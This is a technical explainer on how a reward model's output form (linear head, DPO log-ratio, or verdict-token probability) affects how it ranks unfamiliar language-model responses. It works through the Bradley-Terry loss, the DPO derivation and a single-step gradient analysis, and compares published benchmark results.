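# The output form of reward models and how it changes generalisation

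## How a reward model turns a response into a number

A reward model scores the quality of a response to a prompt. In work on large language models, it is usually a language model that developers have retrained on examples of better and worse answers. Developers need learned scores because fixed rules can judge only some of what people ask for. Unit tests can check whether code works and an answer key can check a sum, but no fixed rule can determine which of two condolence letters is kinder.

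*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of reward models by stage. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. At inference, a system can sample several responses to one prompt and return the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). Developers also use the scores offline to filter machine-written training examples, or to label the better of two responses so that another model can be trained on the pair.

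In all of these uses, the reward model scores responses that were not in its training data. The problem is worst in reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that as the policy changes during training, its responses move further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

How well a reward model extrapolates depends partly on its output form, the rule for computing a response's score from the underlying language model. Two reward models can share training data and starting weights and differ only in this rule. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies such pairs in detail, and most of the definitions below follow that paper.

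### Inside the language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, its backbone, the large pretrained network, turns the sequence so far into a vector of D numbers called the hidden representation. The final vector, h(x, y), represents the prompt x followed by the complete response y.

A second component, the unembedding matrix U, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a row with the hidden representation (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) is that token's logit. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum, and the results are the probabilities of each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is then a product with one factor per token:

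π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is computed from the hidden representation just before its token. The product does not use the last vector, h(x, y), because the language model would use it only to predict what follows the response.

### Learning from pairs

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and the label comes from a human annotator or from another model. The usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, which goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

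loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the reward, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One can read σ of the difference as the reward model's probability that the chosen response wins the comparison. If both responses get the same reward, the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. The loss falls below that value exactly when the chosen response has the higher reward, and it approaches zero as the difference grows. The pair also changes the weights less as the difference grows, because the gradient contains the factor σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ), which is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair and close to 0 for a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin.

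The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the objective requires no absolute scores, as Liu and colleagues note. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a proof therefore does not mean that the poem is better.

To measure generalisation, researchers usually count how often the reward model ranks unseen pairs correctly:

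ranking accuracy = (pairs with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻) + ½ · pairs with equal rewards) / all pairs

A model that gives every response the same score gets 0.5 under this definition, which comes from Razin and colleagues. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle differing user preferences, instead counts a tie as an error. This can matter a good deal for a model that writes out coarse scores such as whole numbers, since it will tie often. In the RMGAP tests, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 66.81% pairwise accuracy as a "verifier" but only 43.77% when it scored responses one at a time, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties may account for part of the shortfall.

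Zhou and Li also report best-of-N accuracy, with four candidates per prompt. The model succeeds only if it scores the right response above all three others. Among 24 model configurations, the highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97% and the highest best-of-N accuracy was 49.27%.

Neither measure accounts for how far apart the rewards are. The reward margin captures this distance as the absolute difference between the rewards of two responses. Razin and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation of the rewards on the test set, because the scale of rewards varies arbitrarily between reward models.

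### Three formulas

The linear-head reward discards the unembedding matrix and puts a single learned vector u, also of D numbers, in its place:

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product. Papers call this kind of model an explicit, scalar or discriminative reward model. It processes the prompt and response in one pass and computes the score from the final hidden representation.

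The log-ratio reward keeps the language model whole and compares it with a fixed copy. Let π be the model under training and π₀ the reference model, usually the checkpoint from which training started. Then

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where β is a positive constant that the developer sets. The literature calls this an implicit reward model, because any language model trained by direct preference optimisation (a method that fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model) defines such a reward as a by-product. Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes the reward accordingly, as β times the sum over all tokens of ln π(token) − ln π₀(token), with each probability conditional on the text before the token. A response earns a high reward if training has made its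 particular tokens more probable than they were.

For the verdict-token reward, the developer puts the prompt and response into a template that ends in a question. Razin and colleagues use "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". With q(x, y) for the filled-in template, the reward is the probability of one token:

r(x, y) = π( Yes | q(x, y) )

Some versions instead use the logit of "Yes", which is also an inner product, between the "Yes" row of U and the hidden representation at the end of the question. The reward thus comes from the model's predicted answer to a question about the response, whereas the log-ratio comes from the probability of the response itself. Other versions put two responses in the template and use the probability of the label "A" or "B".

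A written-judgement reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or preference. Other reward models output a distribution over possible scores, from which one can calculate the average score or a measure of uncertainty.

### One pair under all three

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response is "It is Canberra" and the rejected response is "It is Sydney". All numbers in this example are invented, and each city name counts as one token.

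For example, suppose a linear head has D = 3 (real models have a thousand or more dimensions) and u = (0.5, −1, 2). If the backbone gives the Canberra response the representation (1.0, 0.2, 0.8), its reward is 0.5 − 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.9. If the Sydney response has the representation (1.2, 0.6, 0.3), its reward is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.6.

For the log-ratio, suppose that β = 0.1 and that the trained model and the reference model give the same probabilities to "It" and "is", so these two tokens contribute nothing. Training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers that of "Sydney" from 0.60 to 0.30. The reward is therefore 0.1 · ln 2 = 0.069 for the right answer and 0.1 · ln 0.5 = −0.069 for the wrong one. The trained model would still answer "Sydney" more often than "Canberra", but the reward ranks the two correctly because it measures the change from the reference model.

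If the model gives the verdict token "Yes" a probability of 0.80 after the Canberra response and 0.35 after the Sydney response, those probabilities are the rewards.

| Output form | "It is Canberra" | "It is Sydney" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Log-ratio | 0.069 | −0.069 | 0.139 |
| Verdict token | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

With the linear head, the Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is −ln σ(1.3) = −ln 0.786 = 0.241. Rewards of 11.9 and 10.6, which also differ by 1.3, would give the same loss. If the annotator had chosen Sydney instead, the loss would have been −ln σ(−1.3) = 1.541.

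All three forms rank the pair correctly, so their ranking accuracy on it is the same. The differences in the last column can't be meaningfully compared across forms because the scales are unrelated. A log-ratio can grow large through length alone. Razin and colleagues set β to 0.01, and at that value a loss of 0.04 on a pair requires the two log-ratios to differ by about 320. In responses of up to 512 tokens, many modest changes per token can add up to that gap. Verdict-token rewards are probabilities, so two of them can never differ by more than 1, and the Bradley-Terry loss on them cannot fall below 0.313 however good the model is.

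Verdict-token models are often trained on another loss, the sum of −ln π(Yes) for the chosen response and −ln π(No) for the rejected one. This loss can go to zero. It also requires a "Yes" for the chosen response and a "No" for the rejected one, each judged alone, while Bradley-Terry requires only that the chosen response score higher than the rejected one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar responses

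Accuracy on unseen pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how those pairs differ from the training data. An in-distribution test uses new pairs from the same source as the training data. For example, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat prompts with ranked responses, and tested them on 200 pairs from its separate test set.

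A token-level shift changes the wording or language of the responses but leaves their meaning nearly the same. Razin and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 rewrite both responses in each of those 200 test pairs with as little overlap in wording as possible, and in further versions translate them into French and Spanish. Because the old preference labels remain valid only if the meaning stays the same, the researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and accepted 39. The one they rejected answered a prompt with a unique correct answer, such as the name of a country. They also used another model to check all 400 paraphrases, and it flagged 9 as doubtful. In a smaller experiment, they wrote the responses by hand. For example, a model trained on "A truthful reply is yes" later had to score "My response would be certainly".

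Rewording a response in ways that look minor to a human reader can substantially change a reward model's score. This is partly because, as Pan and colleagues observe, even a slight change to a token sequence produces a sequence that the model has probably never seen.

A domain shift changes the subject or the task. The same chat-trained reward models ranked maths solutions and code from RewardBench, a standard test collection for reward models, and maths solutions from a second collection, RewardMATH.

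Whether a test set counts as a token-level shift or a domain shift depends on the training data. When Razin and colleagues trained on RewardMATH instead, they counted the maths part of RewardBench as a token-level shift and the UltraFeedback chat pairs as a domain shift. That classification involves some judgement, because two maths collections may differ in difficulty or solution style as well as in wording. The paraphrased UltraFeedback responses are therefore the cleaner example of a token-level shift.

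Another test is to paraphrase the prompt. Zhou and Li wrote two rewordings of every prompt in their benchmark, kept the four candidate responses the same, and checked whether a reward model ranked them in the same order under all three versions of the prompt. A model can pass this test and still change its ranking when the responses are reworded.

### Matched comparisons

Published reward models differ in so many ways that ranking them cannot isolate the effect of the output form. Two models in Zhou and Li's results share the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone from the Tulu 3 project. The one with a linear head reached 62.68% pairwise accuracy, and the one with a log-ratio reward reached 55.38%. Zhou and Li used both models as released, so the gap may reflect differences in training data or training recipe as well as the output form.

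Training data alone can change a reward model's accuracy. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses one UltraFeedback test set, with labels from a single scoring model, to compare reward models trained on several preference datasets. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF separated responses by reasonably large margins but did worse than a model trained on SHP. The paper's explanation is that the first two datasets have poor coverage, with too few comparisons relevant to those in the test set.

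In a matched comparison, the reward models share their data and backbone but differ in output form. Razin and colleagues came close to this when they compared linear heads with log-ratios. They trained both forms from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, using three random seeds each. They also checked that both forms fit the training data about equally well, with average training accuracy above 99.3% for each. Without that check, a lower test score might only mean that one model needed more training. They repeated part of the experiment at other learning rates and values of β, because a setting that happens to suit one form could put the other at a disadvantage.

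If the two forms then rank unfamiliar responses differently, the output form is the cause, at least for those data and those model sizes. The experiment does not show which part of the form is responsible. A linear head uses only the final hidden representation, while a log-ratio uses those at every earlier position and also subtracts the score of a reference model. Separating these differences takes further experiments that change one of them at a time.

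Comparisons with the other output forms rarely change only one thing. When Razin and colleagues trained verdict-token models, they kept the same data, backbones and training settings, but switched to the "Yes"/"No" loss and attached the question to the input. Any advantage these models have over the log-ratio could in principle come from either change, or from how the score is read out.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a linear-head model and a written-judgement model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same preference dataset, and found the written-judgement model clearly better at ranking responses on two benchmarks. But the models differed in more than their output form. The linear-head model was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and scored each response separately, while the written-judgement model saw both responses together and learned to predict the label of the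 better one. The written-judgement model also learned how to reason about a pair from human annotators' explanations in the dataset, which a linear head cannot use, so the two models did not learn from the same information. Wang and colleagues call the result preliminary.

Even when reward models are trained on the same dataset, their output forms need different amounts of compute. A linear head needs one pass through the network per response, and a log-ratio needs two, one through the trained model and one through the reference model. A written judgement can run to hundreds of tokens, each needing its own pass, and some methods sample several judgements and take a vote. If written judgements rank responses more accurately, the extra compute may be the reason. A fairer test would use the same amount of compute for the linear head, for example by giving it a larger backbone, though the backbones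 would then no longer match.

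## Linear head against log-ratio: what the comparisons found

The log-ratio formula measures a response's quality by the change in its probability, though the reason is not obvious. The formula comes from reinforcement learning, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it in four steps.

### Four steps to the log-ratio

Developers who train a policy against a reward model usually do not maximise the reward alone. The reward model is accurate only for responses that resemble its training data, so they also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

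E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here E is the average over the responses y that π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the same responses. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π₀.

Next comes the policy that does best on this objective. It has a closed formula:

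π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β · ln Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*, so no policy beats π*. The best policy therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

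Researchers knew this formula before 2023 but had trouble using it, because Z(x) runs over every possible sequence of tokens and nobody can add that up. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

The troublesome term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Since the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term cancels:

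r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β · ln( π*(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · ln( π*(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) )

This leaves a difference of two log-ratios. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the unknown π* with a language model π, puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the weights of π to reduce the loss. The trained weights define a reward model fitted to the preference pairs, and they are also the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty.

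A small invented example shows the cancellation. Suppose a model can give only three answers to the question about Australia's capital, and the reference model gives Canberra a probability of 0.10, Sydney 0.60 and Melbourne 0.30. Let β be 1, and let the true reward be 1 for Canberra and 0 for the others. Then Z = 0.10 · 2.718 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.172, and the best policy gives Canberra 0.232, Sydney 0.512 and Melbourne 0.256. The log-ratio is 0.841 for Canberra and −0.159 for each of the other two. All three values are below the true rewards by the same amount, ln Z = 0.159, so the gap between Canberra and the others is still exactly 1.

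Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt can turn any reward function into a log-ratio. This addition changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so in principle a log-ratio can express any ranking that a linear head can. If it ranks unfamiliar responses worse, the cause must lie in what a finite network learns from a finite set of pairs.

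Unlike a linear head, which starts as an untrained vector and produces a model that can only score, the log-ratio needs no new weights, and the model that computes it can also write the responses. Training requires no sampling from the policy. Anyone who has a DPO-trained model and its reference checkpoint can use the log-ratio to choose training data, as *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes. The paper also argues that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift, while the log-ratio stays aligned with the policy throughout training. The log-ratio does change with the policy by construction, but the preference pairs behind it are no newer than those behind a linear head, and the derivation does not guarantee that it will correctly rank responses unlike the ones in those pairs.

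Rafailov and colleagues left generalisation as an open question, but they had one early result. They took policies trained to summarise Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO policy's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. But this measures how well the two policies write, and a policy can write well even if its log-ratio ranks other models' responses badly.

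### A gap on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the rankings directly. They trained both forms from three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. For training data they used HH-RLHF (people's comparisons of an assistant's replies), Chatbot Arena (users' comparisons of answers from two chatbots) and UltraFeedback (comparisons labelled by GPT-4). They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own training source and on five other datasets, including summaries of Reddit posts and answers researched on the web.

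Across 35 experiments, the two forms were about even on familiar data, with the linear head more accurate in 52% of cases. On the other datasets, the linear head was more accurate in over 90% of cases. Lin and colleagues found that the log-ratio trailed there by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Their averages over three random seeds, in per cent, were as follows.

| Backbone | Training data | Same source: linear head | Same source: log-ratio | Other sources: linear head | Other sources: log-ratio |
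|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Chatbot Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
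| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy on data from the training source is 76.6% for the linear head and 76.7% for the log-ratio. On other sources, the linear head averages 66.3% and the log-ratio 63.5%. The linear head leads on other sources in all nine rows, even those where the log-ratio did better on the training source. But both forms lose at least 10 points on average when the source changes, several times the difference between them. The Gemma-7B row for Chatbot Arena is weak evidence, since its 1.0-point gap is smaller than the variation between seeds.

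The linear head's lead is less uniform on individual test sets. In Lin and colleagues' breakdown of the Gemma-2B results, it wins in 11 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set. With a log-ratio, the model trained on Chatbot Arena ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and Nectar (another chat collection with GPT-4 labels) about a point better, but the model trained on HH-RLHF ranked Nectar pairs 5 points worse. Lin and colleagues observe that the larger losses came with heavier shifts, where both prompts and responses changed.

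They then tested the two changes separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. To change only the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 label the pairs. The linear head did better in both tests. The second result is relevant to the claim that a log-ratio avoids distribution shift, because a changing policy also changes the responses while the prompts stay the same.

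Lin and colleagues also measured how much the gap matters when a reward model labels new training data. They started from Gemma-2B after a first stage of DPO on UltraFeedback. In each further round, the current policy generated eight responses to every prompt in a new set, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair for more DPO. One run scored responses with a separately trained linear head, and the other used the log-ratio from the first stage.

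The measure was AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, the share of prompts on which the model's answer beats GPT-4's after a correction for length. Gemma-2B scored 5.88% originally and 10.09% after the first stage. The same two further rounds then raised the score by 3.8 points to 13.86% with the linear head, and by 1.0 point to 11.13% with the log-ratio. Nearly all of the gain came in the first of these two rounds. The direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size, because the comparison used a single small backbone and Lin and colleagues do not report variation between runs.

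### Pairs that differ in substance but not in style

A second comparison from 2024, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues), found the opposite. Its prompts cover chat, code, maths and safety. Many older test sets pair a better response from a strong model with a worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. RM-Bench prevents this by using GPT-4o for both responses in most pairs, with a subtle error in the wrong one.

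In one chat pair, the correct response describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong response has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". One reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It scored a longer version of the wrong response 4.66.

Each response in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The wrong response has the more elaborate style in the three comparisons labelled Hard, the correct response does in the three labelled Easy, and the styles match in the three labelled Normal.

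For their comparison of output forms, Liu and colleagues used models from the Tulu 2.5 series, a family of openly released models. Each of four preference datasets had produced one linear-head model and one DPO model. The reference model was Tulu-2-13B. They scored the DPO models twice, once with the full log-ratio and once with the trained model's log-probability alone. Average accuracy over all nine comparisons, in per cent, was:

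| Training data | Linear head | Log-ratio | Log-probability without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The log-ratio beat the linear head on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model is responsible, because removing it lowers the log-ratio's accuracy by 6.3 to 14.2 points, to below that of the linear head on every dataset (last column).

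This evidence shows that a log-ratio needs its denominator, which is a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. DPO trains the model's probabilities relative to the reference model, so the log-probability alone was never trained to serve as a reward. It depends heavily on length, because every extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number no greater than 1. A scorer that always preferred the shorter response would get nearly all the Hard comparisons right and nearly all the Easy ones wrong, averaging around 50%. The figures in the last column, 44.6% to 54.4%, fit that pattern, though other faults could produce them too. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of the length effect. A linear head has no such effect to remove, so the column doesn't explain why the log-ratio beat it.

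### Scoring with a missing or wrong reference model

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) used RewardBench, the older test collection, to score more than 80 models, most of them public releases. They retested 14 DPO models without the reference model, and average accuracy fell for every one, by 4.5 to 18.0 points.

The losses varied by category. Tulu 2 13B lost 36.5 points on safety prompts and 19.0 on the trick questions of the Chat Hard section, but gained 2.2 on reasoning. Many of the reasoning pairs are a correct and a faulty version of the same code that differ in only one or two tokens. The correction may matter so little there because the two versions are almost identical in length and wording.

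Using the wrong reference model can lower accuracy more than using none. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar base model for the correct reference, accuracy fell to about that of random guessing. This is a practical problem because some developers release DPO models without saying which checkpoint they used as the reference.

The Qwen 1.5 chat models are among these, and their results look odd. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 53.6% on ordinary chat pairs, where most DPO models exceed 90%, and dropping the reference model raised its score by 35.8 points. The test may have used the wrong reference model. But dropping it also lowered the same model's scores by about 30 points on Chat Hard and 28 on safety, so the reference must have been of some use.

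Even with a suitable reference, the DPO models did poorly on one part of the test, Prior Sets, a group of older preference datasets covering helpfulness dialogues, Reddit answers and summaries. Tulu 2 70B, scored by its log-ratio, and Starling-RM-34B, a linear-head model, were almost equal on ordinary chat pairs, at 97.5% and 96.9%, but scored 52.8% and 71.4% on Prior Sets. Scale helped Tulu 2 only a little, as its 7B and 13B versions scored 47.7% and 49.5%. Some linear-head models had an unfair advantage because their developers had trained them on the matching training sets, but Lambert and colleagues note that this was not true of the Starling models.

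The order reverses on some of the trick questions. In one subset, where the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different prompt, Tulu 2 13B ranked 71.6% of pairs correctly and Starling-RM-34B only 31.3%. In another subset, built from unhelpful GPT-4 outputs, Tulu scored 51.1% and Starling 76.6%. Lambert and colleagues describe the DPO models as more variable, with some excelling on Chat Hard but doing poorly overall. The models also differ in data and backbone, so these contrasts are only suggestive.

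The same limit applies to the Tulu 3 log-ratio model that Zhou and Li tested. It picked the right response out of four 31.07% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li used the proper reference model, the checkpoint from before DPO, so a missing denominator does not explain the low accuracy.

### Recipes, test sets and training data

The use of a reference model can't explain why the two comparisons that share training data disagree. Lin and colleagues also computed the full log-ratio, and their log-ratio models did worse than those with a linear head. If subtracting a reference model were enough to beat a linear head, their log-ratio models should have done better.

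Differences in training recipe are a more plausible explanation. Lin and colleagues tuned each form separately and settled on one pass through the data for the linear head, and two passes at a fifth of the learning rate for the log-ratio, with β at 0.03. In that search, on Gemma-7B and UltraFeedback, accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% for the log-ratio and from 80.0% to 81.4% for the linear head. A bad choice of settings could therefore lower the log-ratio's accuracy by 2.4 points, nearly as much as its average shortfall on unfamiliar data. They chose the settings by accuracy on familiar pairs and then applied them to every other backbone and dataset, but those settings may not be the best ones for unfamiliar pairs.

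The RM-Bench comparison has less control over the training recipe, because Liu and colleagues used models that were already trained. Lambert and colleagues point out that developers commonly train linear heads for one pass and DPO models for several, and that only DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The log-ratio's lead on all four datasets looks like strong evidence against chance but weaker evidence against a recipe effect, because any advantage in how the Tulu team trained its DPO models would probably recur on all four.

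The choice of test pairs could also produce opposite results. People and GPT-4 often prefer the longer and better formatted answer, so attending to style probably helps a reward model somewhat on ordinary preference data. A model that has learned to favour these answers is more accurate on the test sets of Lin and colleagues but less accurate on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where most of the leading models score around 50% or less. If linear heads learn this preference more readily than log-ratios do, they should be more accurate than log-ratios on the first kind of test and less accurate on the second.

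The published figures give this idea only modest support. Tulu 2 13B, scored by its log-ratio, reached 86.9% on Easy comparisons and 37.7% on Hard ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a linear-head model at the top of the RM-Bench ranking, reached 89.0% and 46.6%. Using a log-ratio evidently does not protect a model against the influence of style. The four matched pairs would make a better test, but Liu and colleagues compare them by their average over all nine style combinations, so we can't tell whether the log-ratio's lead comes from the Hard comparisons.

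In both groups' results, the log-ratio compared best with the linear head after training on Chatbot Arena and worst after HH-RLHF. In RM-Bench, it led by 5.3 points after Chatbot Arena and 2.0 after HH-RLHF. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, it trailed on other sources by an average of 2.0 points over the three backbones after Chatbot Arena and 3.8 after HH-RLHF. The pattern was stronger when they ran their Gemma-2B models on RewardBench. There the log-ratio scored 60.1% against the linear head's 56.3% after Chatbot Arena, but 61.6% against 68.5% after HH-RLHF and 63.8% against 69.4% after UltraFeedback.

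Whether the linear head or the log-ratio does better depends partly on the dataset. Two groups using different backbones and test sets agree on which of these two datasets suits the log-ratio better, but with only two datasets in common, the agreement could be a coincidence. Lin and colleagues conjecture that Chatbot Arena helps because RewardBench contains two chat sections. But after training on Chatbot Arena, the log-ratio's largest gain over the linear head was on maths and code (73.6% against 62.0%), which chat data would not explain.

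Razin and colleagues ran the matched experiments most relevant to the recipe. They still found a difference between the two forms, but which form did better depended on the kind of shift. The linear head did better on reworded responses, while the log-ratio did as well or better on new subjects. They trace this pattern to the log-ratio's dependence on the exact tokens in a response. A test that mixes the two kinds of shift could therefore favour either form.

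This does not fit all of the earlier data. After training on UltraFeedback, the Gemma-2B models of Lin and colleagues ranked RewardBench's maths and code pairs correctly 83.0% of the time with a linear head and 71.7% with a log-ratio. Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback data and tested on RewardBench, but found no such advantage for the linear head across their six backbones. They trained on 2,000 pairs, while Lin and colleagues used about 100,000, and the two groups also chose different settings. Either difference might explain the conflict.

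## Why the log-ratio follows exact words: one training step worked through

The log-ratio's dependence on exact tokens can already be seen in a single training step. Razin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) take one preference pair, update the weights once to reduce the loss on it, and calculate how the update changes the reward of a response outside the training data. This change differs between the two output forms.

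### How one pair changes the reward of another response

Gradient descent trains a model in small steps. The gradient of a function, written ∇, is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Each step subtracts η times the gradient of the loss from the weights, where η is a small constant called the learning rate. Let (x′, y′) be a prompt and response that the training data does not contain. After one step, their reward has changed by

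Δr(x′, y′) ≈ −η · ⟨ ∇r(x′, y′), ∇loss ⟩

The approximation leaves out terms of order η². These are tiny at the learning rates common for reward models, such as the 10⁻⁶ that Razin and colleagues use in several experiments.

For the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair (x, y⁺, y⁻), the gradient is −g · ( ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ). Here g is the factor σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ), which shrinks as the model learns the pair. Substituting this gives

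Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · g · ⟨ ∇r(x′, y′), ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ⟩

An unseen response therefore gains reward if its gradient has a larger inner product with the chosen response's gradient than with the rejected response's. This holds for any output form trained on this loss, but the gradient of r depends on the form.

Razin and colleagues hold the backbone fixed to keep the formulas readable. Training then changes only the vector u for the linear head, and only the unembedding matrix U for the log-ratio. They justify this simplification by citing a competitive reward model that other researchers trained on a frozen backbone.

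### The linear head compares whole responses

A linear-head reward is ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩, so its gradient with respect to u is just h(x, y). The change in reward becomes

Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · ⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩

The formula is exact because the reward is linear in u. It depends on the tokens of the three responses only through their hidden representations. If the backbone gives two differently worded responses similar vectors, a training step changes their rewards by similar amounts.

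Suppose the prompt is "Do you enjoy helping people?", the chosen response is "yes" and the rejected response is "no". Nobody has trained the model on "certainly" or "nope". In this invented example, the representations have two dimensions, u starts at (0, 0), and η is 0.1, far larger than in practice. All rewards start at zero, so g is 0.5. The chosen representation minus the rejected one is (1.8, −0.2), so the step moves u to 0.1 · 0.5 · (1.8, −0.2) = (0.09, −0.01).

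| Response | In training? | Representation | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | chosen | (1.0, 0.4) | +0.086 |
| no | rejected | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.078 |
| certainly | no | (0.9, 0.7) | +0.074 |
| nope | no | (−0.7, 0.3) | −0.066 |

After one step on "yes" and "no", the model already ranks "certainly" above "nope". This is because I chose similar vectors for words with similar meanings, and not because of the formula, which contains nothing about meaning.

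### The log-ratio compares tokens

The log-ratio's gradient comes from the probabilities of individual tokens. To make a token more probable after a given context, a training step moves that token's row of U towards the context's hidden representation. Because softmax probabilities must add up to 1, the step also moves every row, including that one, away from the representation in proportion to the current probability of the row's own token.

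Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, the inner product of two gradients is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Let s be a token of the unseen response and a the context before it, meaning the prompt and all earlier tokens. Let t be a token of a training response and b the context before that. The change in reward is

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · g · β² · [ Σ ρ(s, t⁺) · ⟨h(a), h(b⁺)⟩ − Σ ρ(s, t⁻) · ⟨h(a), h(b⁻)⟩ ]

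The first sum pairs every token of the unseen response with every token of the chosen one, and the second pairs them with every token of the rejected one. The formula has the inner products of hidden representations in common with the linear head, but it multiplies each of them by a coefficient:

ρ(s, t) = [1 if s = t, otherwise 0] − π(s | b) − π(t | a) + Σᵥ π(v | a) · π(v | b)

The last term sums over the whole vocabulary and measures how similar the next-token predictions are in the two contexts. Razin and colleagues show that ρ always lies between −2 and 2.

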